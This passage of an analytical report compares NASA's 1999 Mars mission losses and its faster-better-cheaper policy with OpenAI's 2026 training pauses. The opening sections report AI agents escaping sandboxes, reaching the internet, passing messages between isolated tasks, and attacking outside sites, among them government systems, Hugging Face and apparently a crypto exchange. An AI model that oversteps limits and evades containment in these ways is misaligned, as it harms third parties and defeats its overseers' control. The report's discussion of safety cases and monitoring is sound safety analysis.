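OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If the company stopped its other work only when it announced the decision, that part of the pause lasted about six days.

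On 23 October, OpenAI described its changes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Models now trained offline behind several layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models attacked to find weaknesses. The attacking models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

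### Safety cases and staged safeguards

OpenAI now wants to make a more formal argument, called a safety case, before it trains its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release.

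A useful safety case lists the assumptions behind its conclusion. In its report on the September incident, OpenAI wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect an attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the conclusion based on it. Polar Lander's project had no comparable document, although its claim that a false touchdown signal was harmless depended on a similar assumption, that the software ignored early readings.

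The example also shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI had written down the assumption that mattered, but it was false, and writing it down did not test it. Someone still has to try to break each important assumption, as OpenAI's models later did with the new training environment.

A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Feakins and colleagues also think that AI developers need to rethink how they use safety cases. A document that only looks like a safety case could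 do harm if managers give it the trust a rigorous one deserves.

In November, OpenAI set out safeguards for three stages of a model's development and use. During research, it contains models, and before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, training stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This addresses the shutdown that failed in September, but the 35 seconds excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop.

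The earlier safeguards are useful because a lab may face serious risks before it releases a model. NASA's spacecraft could do little harm on the ground, so launch was the natural point for a final decision. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems while the models were still in development, so a condition on public release would not have prevented the attacks.

### Whether the pauses amount to a "do not launch" rule

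OpenAI did stop, and its August announcement described "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. No law forced it to pause, and President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, saw the first pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

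The pauses still differ from the Young team's rule, under which managers hold back a system until they have evidence that it is ready. OpenAI let its agents run and stopped after it discovered that they had escaped. The framework did play some part in the first pause, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra was approaching the Critical threshold was a reason for caution before an accident. But the company announced that pause only after the attack on Hugging Face.

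OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and its first judgement was at least partly wrong. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI described its stronger controls. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concluded that those controls were insufficient. He added that the full extent of the problem was unclear, because Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

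The second restart was better prepared because OpenAI had named two conditions in advance and had used its models to search hard for other gaps. But the company published its explanation three weeks after the restart, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand. NASA had a similar problem when managers were sincerely reassured by answers from their own project teams.

Both pauses were also short. NASA would have had to wait 26 months to fix Polar Lander, while OpenAI stopped most of its work for days or weeks. A short pause is less disruptive, which is a good reason to pause more often, but it is little evidence of what a lab would do if it needed six months and a rival was about to release a better model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said the real test was whether the company's framework would hold under commercial pressure.

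OpenAI's answer to this concern is that labs should follow the same rules. In September, it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. By December it was proposing a series of shared thresholds, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people could monitor the model. OpenAI argued that a lab pausing alone can fall behind its competitors, whereas common rules would let each lab know what the others had to do.

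A shared rule would remove much of the reason for a clause about rivals. However, OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

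## Whether pressure caused the failures

The investigators' remedies rest on the belief that tight budgets and fixed dates weakened NASA's checks, and that stronger checks would have saved the missions. The argument has four steps:

1. NASA gave the projects less money, time or staff than their work required.
2. The projects therefore dropped or weakened some of their checks.
3. Those checks would have caught the errors that ended the missions.
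4. Pressure on cost and schedule therefore caused the losses.

Any of the first three steps could be true without the next. A project with a small budget can keep its tests by giving up an instrument, engineers who have time for a test can skip it through carelessness, and a test can miss the fault.

### The argument applied to each loss

The evidence for the first step is strong for Mars '98. The Young team considered it underfunded by at least 30 percent, and the Stephenson board told NASA that the Mars programme had accepted significant cuts in money and staff compared with earlier projects. The programme also gave the operations project more work with fewer people and less money, and the project did not object.

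The second and third steps have to be checked separately for each loss.

| Loss | Check that might have caught the error | Evidence that pressure weakened the check | Evidence that the check would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 2 | Impact test of a complete, powered-on probe | Strong: managers deleted it partly because of the schedule | Weak: nobody knows why the probes failed |
| Mars Polar Lander | Second leg deployment, after technicians corrected the wiring | Indirect: the project was short of people and margin | Fairly strong, if the engine shutdown destroyed the lander |
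| Mars Climate Orbiter | Full test of the ground software | Indirect: the project was short of people and experience | Strong: the error was in the software's output |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Formal report on the thruster data | Mixed: the navigators were busy, but a report takes little time | Moderate: someone still had to investigate |

None of the three losses has strong evidence for every step from pressure to failure. In its summary report to NASA, the Young team blamed inadequate margin for gaps in Mars '98's analysis and testing, but did not show that anyone decided against a second leg test to save time or money. The engineers may have thought the corrected wiring made a second test unnecessary.

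The Stephenson board also gave less weight to the cuts than the four-step argument does. After describing them, it wrote that, "more importantly", the project had lacked discipline in developing, checking and operating the spacecraft. According to FYI's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000), the committee's chair, James Sensenbrenner, drew a similar conclusion from the reports and called effective management NASA's major issue. Spear went further, writing that a lack of money or time is never an excuse for failure, because a project manager should have the courage to say that a project cannot be done with the resources available.

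Blaming management does not rule out pressure as a cause, because pressure works partly through managers. A manager with too few people has less time to make sure that staff report anomalies. Spear himself thought unstable funding and growing requirements had added to the strain of tight cost caps on some later missions. But good managers can sometimes make up for a cut, so pressure alone may not be enough to cause a failure.

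Suppose pressure raised a mission's chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent. Most missions under pressure would still succeed, but about two-thirds of the failures would not have happened without it. Investigators might not be able to tell which failures those were. The best evidence for this kind of cause comes from comparing many missions.

### Three successes and three failures

The Young team compared Mars Global Surveyor with Climate Orbiter, Pathfinder with Polar Lander, and Deep Space 1 with Deep Space 2. The missions in each pair were similar but had different results. JPL managed all six within a few years of each other, so the comparison rules out some explanations, such as a difference between NASA centres.

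The successful missions had more margin or flexibility and more experienced leaders than the failed ones, which fits the argument that pressure caused the failures. But because the same missions had both advantages, nobody can say whether an experienced manager with Mars '98's budget would have succeeded or failed in a different way.

The sample is also very small. Two of the five projects failed, counting Mars '98 as one project. Five projects form ten possible pairs, so a trait that two projects shared by chance would match the two failures one time in ten. The team considered several traits, which makes at least one accidental match more likely.

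Its members also knew the results when they judged whether a project's margin or management had been adequate, which could affect their judgement. For example, Lehman and colleagues wrote that Deep Space 1 had only two months of preparation and began development without approved objectives or success criteria. If the spacecraft had failed, investigators would probably have listed that hurried start among the causes.

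### Lewis and WIRE

Two other FBC missions failed before Mars '98 did. Mosher, Bitten and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, described both in *Evaluating Small Satellites* (1999).

NASA launched Lewis, a satellite for testing new Earth-observing instruments, on 23 August 1997. Its engineers had adapted an earlier satellite's orientation control system, but had not analysed carefully enough how it would behave on a spacecraft that spun about a different axis. Lewis went into a flat spin, its solar panels stopped producing power and its batteries ran down. Controllers lost contact after three days, and the satellite fell back into the atmosphere on 28 September.

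Lewis is the clearest evidence that pressure contributed to the failures, because its investigators named "cost and schedule pressure" as an indirect cause. They also criticised weak engineering discipline and changes to the requirements without enough extra resources, and wanted projects priced realistically from the start. NASA had this report in February 1998, ten months before it launched Climate Orbiter. By then it was too late to change the original budget for Mars '98, but there was still time to add tests or people.

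The Wide-Field Infrared Explorer, or WIRE, was a small space telescope launched on 4 March 1999. Frozen hydrogen kept its detectors cold, and a cover protected them from sunlight. When controllers switched on the electronics, a power surge fired the explosive devices that held the cover in place. The cover came off too early, sunlight warmed the telescope, and all the hydrogen escaped within 48 hours of launch.

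The component responsible was known to behave this way when switched on, but the designers had not considered the consequences. WIRE's investigators recommended detailed reviews by independent specialists and tests of how electronics behave at start-up, especially where a mistake would be irreversible. The Stephenson board listed the WIRE findings under reviews, testing and monitoring, but not under cost and schedule.

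WIRE and Polar Lander probably failed in similar ways, since a brief false signal could have ruined either one and a realistic test might have revealed it. That makes the third step of the argument more plausible but adds little to the second, because the board's summary gives no sign that WIRE's engineers skipped the test for lack of time or money.

### What the board's table of themes can show

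The Stephenson board compared eight investigations and studies in a table of recurring themes, and described all eight as failure investigations. But only four examined what went wrong with a single spacecraft: Climate Orbiter, WIRE, Lewis and the solar observatory SOHO. The other four were general reviews of Boeing's rockets, Lockheed Martin's work, the space shuttle and FBC itself.

| Theme | All eight sources | The four on single spacecraft |
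|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 6 | 3 |
| Risk management | 6 | 3 |
| Testing | 6 | 3 |
| Communication | 5 | 3 |
| Cost and schedule | 2 | 1 |

Cost and schedule appear in the table only for Lewis and for Spear's study of FBC, but this may understate the role of pressure. As with staffing, investigators may have recorded a poor review without asking whether the project had the money and time for a better one. The table also omits cost and schedule for Climate Orbiter, even though the same report criticises the mission's managers for concentrating on them at the expense of risk.

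The board took many entries from recommendations, not from findings about causes. It also classified some narrowly. For example, SOHO's investigators complained that a set of changes had received no independent review, but the board counted this under testing, not reviews. The totals are therefore a rough guide to what worried investigators, and a difference of one or two between themes means little.

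A larger problem is that the table has no successful missions to compare with the failures. The board heard about the lessons of three successes, Pathfinder, Lunar Prospector and the Chandra X-ray Observatory, but left them out of the table. The table therefore cannot show whether poor reviews were just as common in successful missions. If three-quarters of both failed and successful missions had poor reviews, the reviews would not help to explain the failures.

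### Complexity, cost and schedule

In May 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation presented a study of more than 40 American missions launched between 1990 and 1999 that tried to include successes as well as failures. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Corp. finds formula for failure in faster-better-cheaper* described the study as a way to predict when a probe had been developed too fast or too cheaply to work.

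Bearden gave each spacecraft a complexity score between 0 and 1. He ranked the spacecraft on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged each one's rankings. He then fitted curves relating complexity to cost and development time. The curve for time was roughly:

months of development = 20.4 × e^(1.24 × complexity)

Bearden found that complex missions failed more often, and treated a mission as risky if it fell well below the curves relating cost and development time to complexity. A spacecraft with a complexity score of 0.5 would typically take 38 months to develop, and one with a score of 0.9 about 62. The cost curve fit the data well (R² = 0.80), but the time curve fit less well (R² = 0.46).

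Analysts at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center doubted Bearden's result, partly because their own experience with small FBC missions had been better. In *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, Smart, Fryer and Born (2001) tried to reproduce it with 14 characteristics, because several of Bearden's 21 measured nearly the same thing. They also lacked data on two missions. The link between complexity and cost weakened to 0.66, and the link between complexity and time almost vanished, at 0.07. Only half of the failed missions had been cheaper or faster than average for their complexity.

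Smart and colleagues also approximated Bearden's original scores. Applying Bearden's time curve to the approximated scores gives the following results for five of the missions that the Young team studied.

| Mission | Complexity | Predicted months | Actual months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 71 | 18 | Success |
| Deep Space 1 | 0.90 | 62 | 33 | Success |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 62 | 30 | Lost |
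| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 53 | 30 | Lost |
| Pathfinder | 0.73 | 51 | 36 | Success |

All five were developed much faster than the curve predicts, and the fastest, Mars Global Surveyor, succeeded. It could be developed quickly because it inherited instruments and subsystems from Mars Observer, and a complexity score does not account for this inheritance. Development time alone therefore does not separate the successes from the failures here. Neither does cost, since on the same approximate data both Mars '98 spacecraft cost slightly or much more than Bearden's curve predicts.

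The cost curve may set too low a standard for a Mars mission. About half of the missions in the sample were not NASA's, and some were small satellites designed to last only hours or days. When Smart and colleagues removed the non-NASA missions, R² for cost fell from 0.78 to 0.51. They also found that a spacecraft's complexity score depended heavily on its mass. The Goddard group had an interest in defending its own missions, but others can check these weaknesses in the method.

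According to The Space Review, the later Mars Exploration Rovers fell among the failures on Bearden's chart of development time but among mostly successful missions on the chart of cost. Bearden thought they were developed very quickly but adequately funded. Both rovers succeeded, which suggests that money can make up for a short schedule, though one project cannot establish this.

Fixed launch dates may still be dangerous. Bitten (2008) compared 10 planetary missions, most of which had to meet a launch window, with 56 missions in Earth orbit. Schedules grew by an average of 4 percent for the planetary missions and 38 percent for those in Earth orbit. Three of the 10 planetary missions failed completely and another four fell short. Of the missions in Earth orbit, 9 percent failed completely and 7 percent fell short. These results are consistent with projects leaving problems unsolved when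 they cannot delay a launch. But planetary missions are also harder, with long journeys and little chance of repair, so the launch window alone does not explain the difference.

### The record of cheap and expensive missions

FBC's early record is surprising if the policy made failure likely. Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer who worked on military procurement, pointed out in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) that nine of the first ten missions succeeded. He used a list of 16 missions from Howard McCurdy's history of the policy. Four of the five missions in 1999 failed, and 10 of the 16 succeeded overall. NASA's own Integrated Action Team put the success rate at about two in three, according to *NASA's core policy over last decade gets closer look* (Clark, 2001).

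Expensive missions had failures too. NASA lost Mars Observer, and the main antenna of Galileo, its large Jupiter mission, never opened fully. In *Learning from Other People’s Mistakes*, Cheng and Smith attribute most satellite mishaps to engineering mistakes and discuss a failed 1999 launch in the Defense Support Program, a military programme outside FBC. These cases show that mistakes happen even on large budgets, but we can't tell from them whether small budgets make mistakes more common.

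Mosher and colleagues came closer to answering that question when, before the Mars losses, they compared 18 FBC missions with 10 traditional ones. Five of the FBC missions failed completely (28 percent), compared with one of the traditional missions (10 percent). If the policy made no difference, at least five of the six failures would still fall among the FBC missions about 28 percent of the time by chance, so the difference is only weak evidence that the policy raised the failure rate.

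Their count also includes a satellite that never separated properly from its rocket, and another, Clark, that NASA cancelled before launch because of rising costs and other problems. Without these two, the FBC failure rate is 3 in 16, or 19 percent. Cancelling Clark arguably shows that managers were willing to stop a troubled project.

Ward argued that the timing of the failures also counts against blaming the policy, because a flawed method should have produced failures spread evenly over the years, not bunched in 1999. He suggested that people had become tired or overconfident, or that NASA had pushed too far. But pressure would also produce bunching if NASA tightened budgets or raised its demands over time. Three of the four losses in 1999 were also related, since they were Polar Lander, its sister spacecraft and the probes it carried.

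McCurdy's later work supports the idea that conditions changed. *The rocket science of low-cost innovation*, published in strategy+business, describes his 2013 study of 31 low-cost missions, in which he compared each mission's cost with the cost expected for its complexity.

| Group of missions | Funding and management | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 | Small, close-knit teams, mostly at one NASA centre | 0 |
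| Next 14 | Less money for their complexity, with work divided among contractors | 8 |
| Last 10 | Two to three times the resources for their complexity | 0 |

If the eight losses had been spread at random among the 31 missions, all of them would have fallen in the middle group only about once in 2,600 tries. Those odds overstate the evidence, because McCurdy knew which missions had failed when he divided them into groups. Still, failures appeared when funding tightened and stopped when it increased, as we would expect if pressure caused them.

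The middle group was also managed differently, so money was not the only thing that changed. McCurdy found that its managers typically faced two of three disadvantages: less money, a weaker team culture and work split between more organisations. NASA chose the Mars '98 missions in 1995, two years before Pathfinder landed, although strategy+business describes Mars '98 as following Pathfinder's success. Overconfidence after Pathfinder therefore cannot explain the project's original plan, though it could have made managers less careful later.

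### Whether the policy was worth its failures

Ward's main defence of faster, better, cheaper was that NASA should count successes per dollar, not per attempt. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single traditional mission, and ten of them succeeded. Ward thought even 10,000 extra failures would be financially acceptable if they did not raise the total cost.

This argument treats a small success as equal to a large one. Mosher and colleagues tried to correct for this by multiplying each mission's number of instruments by the months they operated. FBC missions produced 0.82 instrument-months per million dollars, compared with 0.52 for traditional missions. That is a 57 percent advantage, although the paper's conclusion gives it as 74 percent. The measure also counts every instrument equally, even though scientists wouldn't value all the instruments on a single mission the same.

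Dillon and Madsen (2014), in *The legacy of Faster-Better-Cheaper*, compared the scientific publications from all of NASA's uncrewed missions between 1974 and 2007. They found that faster, better, cheaper missions produced more publications per dollar, even when frequently cited publications were given more weight. They thought the stigma of the failures had kept NASA from learning from the policy. Universe Today, discussing a study of scientific output by mission cost, argued that large missions produce the most comprehensive breakthroughs.

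Mosher and colleagues also calculated how much extra NASA could sensibly spend to prevent failures. Without any failures, the FBC missions would have produced 0.97 instrument-months per million dollars:

0.97 ÷ 0.82 − 1 ≈ 18 percent

NASA would get more science by accepting some losses unless preventing every failure added less than 18 percent to the cost of each mission. Ward's figures of 10 successes in 16 missions give a higher limit of 60 percent (16 ÷ 10 − 1), assuming the missions were equally valuable. The Young team's estimate of a 30 percent shortfall falls between the two limits, so it is unclear whether giving every mission that much more money would have been worthwhile.

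These calculations measure the policy's value, but a policy can be good value and still cause failures. Ward and McCurdy did not deny that NASA sometimes cut too far. Ward quoted McCurdy's finding that FBC went wrong when managers "reduced cost and schedule faster than they lessened complexity". By this account, a small budget is safe if the mission is simple enough, which also explains how Pathfinder could succeed on a small budget after its team adjusted what the mission would do.

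The National Research Council's *Assessment of Mission Size Trade-offs for NASA's Earth and Space Science Missions* (2000) reached a similar position. NASA commissioned the study after a Senate request. The council's committee found FBC methods useful for missions of any size. It expected small, quick missions to be riskier than traditional ones, but thought NASA could handle the risk with sound management and enough good staff to match each mission's complexity. It cited Lewis and Climate Orbiter as warnings against careless changes to technical management.

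### Hindsight and the missing control group

NASA never built a second Mars '98 with the same goals and more money, so there is no direct way to know what the extra money would have changed. Jones's *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* argues that FBC and changes in government purchasing led NASA to dismantle its traditional reliability engineering, and that the Mars losses followed. The order of events is consistent with pressure having caused the failures, but much else changed at NASA in the same years.

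Concerns raised before the Mars losses are useful because knowledge of the losses could not have influenced them. The Lewis investigation is one example. Another is *Success factors and future challenges in the management of faster-better-cheaper projects* (Pate-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), which draws on case studies from 1997 and 1998 of Cassini, Pathfinder, Mars Global Surveyor and Deep Space 1. The paper attributes the early FBC successes to simpler designs, standardisation and the use of commercial parts and talent, but warns that most of these practices had possible drawbacks and might not work in the long run.

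None of their four missions failed, so they could not compare successes with failures. They also published the paper after the Mars losses, which may have affected what they emphasised. But they had noticed weaknesses in projects that were going well, when they had little reason to look for causes of failure.

The Stephenson board suggested a more systematic way to avoid hindsight. Projects would estimate their risk of failure before launch, and NASA would later compare the estimates with the results. If every project launched with an estimated risk below 5 percent and 30 percent of missions failed, NASA would know its estimates were too low. The board used 5 percent as an illustration, not as NASA's actual estimate for these missions.

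Ward's 16 missions show how strong such a comparison could be. If each had a 5 percent chance of failure and the missions were independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures would be:

P(k) = C(16, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(16 − k)

Here C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* missions from 16. On average, fewer than one mission would fail. Adding the probabilities for six or more failures gives about 0.00008, or one in 12,000. If each mission instead had a 30 percent chance of failure, six or more would fail about one time in three.

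The missions were not really independent. If Climate Orbiter, Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 are counted as one failed mission, there were four failures in 14 missions. If each mission had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of four or more failures would be about 1 in 240. That is much less extreme than the result when the three are counted separately, but bad luck would still be a poor explanation.

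The calculation can show that a risk estimate was too low, but not whether pressure, inexperience or harder goals raised the risk. To separate these causes, NASA would also have to record each project's margin, staffing and complexity before launch, then compare many missions that differed in only some of these respects.

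## What NASA changed and whether it lasted

NASA was already preparing an orbiter and a lander for the 2001 launch window, so it had to act before it was settled how far pressure had caused the losses. It first changed who ran the Mars programme, then began changing the rules for all its projects.

### One person in charge at each end

When NASA released the Young team's findings in March 2000, it cancelled the 2001 lander but went ahead with the orbiter. NASA (2000) also announced that Scott Hubbard of Ames Research Center would become Mars programme director at headquarters. Until then, several headquarters officials had been giving JPL instructions. JPL set up its own Mars programme office under Firouz Naderi. Each organisation now had one person who could tell the other that the money would not cover a mission, which nobody had clearly done for Mars '98.

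JPL also put its engineering practice in writing, having relied more on its managers' experience in the 1990s. Its *Design Principles* cover topics such as margins and testing, and its *Flight Project Practices* cover how to manage and review a project. Projects need approval to depart from them. When a new manager wants to drop a test, a written rule gives someone outside the project a chance to refuse.

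### Which recommendations became rules

The Integrated Action Team's plan of December 2000 turned the investigators' recommendations into 17 actions for the whole agency. Each had a responsible office at headquarters and a target date, and most of the dates were in the first half of 2001. Many involved revising NPG 7120.5, NASA's procedures for managing programmes and projects.

These procedures already required every project to have a plan for managing risk. NASA issued them in April 1998, eight months before it launched Climate Orbiter, but the team found that projects still applied them unevenly. Written requirements therefore did not guarantee consistent practice, and the new plan left much to each project's judgement.

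| Subject | What the plan required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Managers approve a risk plan before full development begins | How much risk is acceptable on each mission |
| Software | Projects consider independent checks of critical software | Which software needs them |
| Testing | Every project plans and carries out thorough testing | How, and how much |
| Reviews | Projects hold certain kinds of review and report how they closed each issue | How to adapt the reviews to the project |
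| Reserves | Centre directors examine whether they are adequate | Any minimum amount |

NASA described the actions as "intentionally not overly prescriptive", so that teams could adapt them. That flexibility is reasonable for an agency that flies both space shuttles and small satellites, but it was a weak answer to the problems with testing. The team had found that shortages sometimes led projects to depart from "test as you fly", and its remedy was more guidance and a check of each project's test plans. Managers who were short of money could still convince themselves that a reduced set of tests was thorough.

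The plan finally gave FBC an official definition, as a philosophy of accepting "prudent mission risk" while using sound methods to save time and money. The team thought the same principles should apply to everything NASA did, so the plan did not create separate rules for FBC projects. It also defined acceptable risk as risk that the project, its governing council and its customer all understand and agree to.

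NASA meant its strongest new check to be temporary. After the Mars losses, the directors of NASA's centres appointed "Red Teams" of experts from outside their own centres to examine missions before launch. Some of these teams demanded more tests and analysis, all of which NASA completed before launch. Every mission between the Mars losses and the plan met its objectives. NASA intended to continue such practices, as appropriate, until the plan's other actions were fully in place, and then to depend more on projects following the revised procedures.

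Some members of Congress doubted that FBC should continue. FYI reported that Vernon Ehlers called it "faster, worse, cheaper" at a hearing in April 2000. John Casani said at the same hearing that an "about face" would be unwise.

### Odyssey, the rovers and Phoenix

The 2001 orbiter, Mars Odyssey, was an early test of whether JPL and Lockheed Martin could do better together. It reached Mars in October 2001 and was still working more than two decades later. NASA spent about $165 million developing this one spacecraft and its instruments, compared with about $190 million for both Mars '98 spacecraft.

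NASA built two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in about three years for the 2003 launch window. Their development cost about $645 million, more than three times as much as Mars '98, and inflation explains little of the difference. The project needed the money partly because its tests went badly. Parachutes tore apart in drop tests, and one failed to open properly in a wind tunnel. Airbags ripped when engineers threw them against rocks in a vacuum chamber. Engineers redesigned both in time for launch. A project on the Mars '98 budget might have found the same faults and been unable to pay for the repairs, or might never have run the tests.

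Both rovers landed in January 2004 for missions planned to last 90 Martian days. Spirit lasted six years and Opportunity more than fourteen. Less than three weeks after landing, however, Spirit began repeatedly restarting its computer because its memory held more files than the software could handle. Ground tests had not reproduced this condition. Engineers could still communicate with the rover and fixed the problem from Earth.

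Phoenix, which landed in May 2008, is the closest NASA came to flying Polar Lander again with more money and time. It used the stored hardware of the cancelled 2001 lander and, like Polar Lander, was designed to land on pulsed engines, a method that had worried the Casani board. Engineers spent years looking for faults in the design. Their work on the landing radar, including helicopter tests, showed that it could mistake the discarded heat shield for the ground, and they corrected this before the landing. Phoenix also transmitted telemetry all the way down, as the boards had wanted.

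Phoenix cost about $420 million, even though NASA started with a spacecraft that was already largely built. Its success suggests that Polar Lander's basic design was sound and that the earlier project lacked the work needed to make it safe. However, Phoenix is only one landing, and its engineers knew how Polar Lander had probably crashed, an advantage that more money alone would not have given the Mars '98 team.

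Old habits also contributed to the crash of Genesis, another JPL and Lockheed Martin project, which launched after the reports. The spacecraft collected particles of the solar wind and crashed in Utah in September 2004 because its parachutes never opened. The design had placed the sensors that should have triggered them the wrong way round. Its investigators blamed, among other things, misplaced confidence in an inherited design, a failure to follow the "test as you fly" principle, and the FBC philosophy itself. Much of the development of Genesis predated the boards' reports, so the crash is better evidence that new reviews can miss old mistakes than that the new rules had failed.

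### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the external tank had struck the wing during launch and broken its heat protection.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) described FBC as NASA's slogan for the 1990s, when the agency kept its ambitions and tried to pay for them by becoming more efficient. The board did not condemn FBC as a policy for robotic missions, and it listed Goldin's success in winning acceptance for it among the positive changes of his time at NASA. The board was troubled by how the wider search for savings affected the shuttle.

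| Measure | Change between 1993 and 2002–03 |
|---|---|
| NASA's budget, in purchasing power | Down 13 percent |
| Shuttle budget, in purchasing power | Down about 40 percent |
| Shuttle workforce, including contractors | From 30,091 to 17,462 |
| NASA's own shuttle staff | From 3,781 to 1,718 |

NASA was also under schedule pressure to deliver Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by a fixed date. Foam had struck the shuttle on a flight a few months before Columbia's, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Node 2 deadline encouraged managers to keep flying. During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted pictures of its wing, but managers had decided that the foam was only a maintenance problem before anyone had begun to analyse it.

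NASA had received a warning about the shuttle in the same month as the reports on Mars. According to Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction*, a shuttle review led by Henry McDonald of Ames found that shortages of money and staff were eroding safety. McDonald's team also thought that reliance on past successes was weakening NASA's risk management. The Integrated Action Team, whose plan was partly an answer to this review, still wrote that safety "considerations have not and will not be compromised" on human missions.

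Two years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems in the shuttle programme that McDonald's team and the Integrated Action Team had described. This is the most direct evidence that part of the plan did not take effect, but it is weaker evidence about JPL, which had its own rules and was landing spacecraft successfully. The shuttle's problems were also much older than FBC, and two years is a short time to change how thousands of people raise concerns.

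After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, investigators recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, which was the point of the recommendation. In 1990, congressional auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. In 2002, a task force warned that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. NASA still had not centralised funding for the field centres' safety offices when it lost the shuttle Columbia.

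The Columbia board therefore wanted an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Such an authority would have been useful on Mars '98, where the people who decided whether to repeat a test also had to meet the budget.

The board wanted a permanent authority because it expected caution to fade. It made 29 recommendations, and Warwick reported that the board had no confidence in flying the shuttle for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. People check more carefully after an accident because they remember it. As successes accumulate and staff leave, the checks start to seem wasteful again. NASA set up technical authorities and still has them, but later based them largely in the centres' own engineering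 and safety organisations. This keeps them close to the work but makes them less independent of the centres' projects than the board had proposed.

### Lunar Trailblazer

Lunar Trailblazer was a small spacecraft for mapping water on the Moon. A scientist at Caltech led the mission, and JPL managed it and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, as they had for Mars '98. NASA put it in Class D, the category for missions on which it accepts the most risk. It launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost contact the next day. The mission cost $72 million, according to NPR (2026), which obtained NASA's report on the failure through a freedom of information request.

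The review board interviewed more than 50 people and finished its work in August 2025. Melito (2025), in *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*, traced the loss to several faults that made one another worse:

1. A sign error in the software pointed the solar panels directly away from the Sun.
2. A protection system had the wrong voltage limit, so it reacted to surges that had not happened and helped to reset the spacecraft.
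3. Controllers turned the panels towards the Sun but did not save the correction in permanent memory, so each reset turned them away again.
4. The radio came back from resets in the wrong configuration. For about four hours controllers could detect its signal but not send the commands they had prepared.
5. The radio finally restarted correctly, and within five minutes the battery ran down.

The board thought controllers could have recovered from any one of these faults with enough time. Several of the weaknesses behind the faults resembled those investigators had found in 1999.

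| | Mars '98 | Lunar Trailblazer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Legs, sensors and software together | Solar panels with the final flight software |
| Concern closed too easily | Project accepted Lockheed Martin's answers without independent advice | A note that the panels turned in opposite directions, closed on the basis that software allowed for it |
| Information lost on the way | A ban on early touchdown readings never reached the software requirements | A corrected voltage limit never reached the software |
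| JPL's presence at the contractor | A small team, mostly at a distance | One resident, who left in 2023 and was not replaced |
| Staffing | One engineer in many key areas | No chief engineer at Lockheed Martin for two years |

The panel test was on Trailblazer's list of tests that it was not supposed to skip. Lockheed Martin tested how the panels moved, but without the final software and commands, and nobody recognised this as an exception to testing the system as it would fly. The missing test never appeared on the project's list of risks. NASA had therefore kept the rule from 1999 in its procedures, but too few people on the project had time to notice the violation.

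A launch date can also constrain a team's decisions even if the launch later slips. Trailblazer was going to share a rocket with another mission, but NASA moved it to a different rocket, which brought the planned launch forward from late 2024 to late 2023. The team considered replacing a troublesome power system but ruled this out, partly because of the date. The launch then slipped by more than a year, which the engineers might have used well if they had known they would have it.

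Something similar happened with the budget. Lockheed Martin finished assembly and testing with some reserves left, then paused for about six weeks before launch to keep costs down. Nobody asked to spend the reserves on looking for faults, perhaps because people took the spending limits as fixed, as JPL's managers did on Mars '98. A reserve does little good if people are so used to saving money that they don't ask for it.

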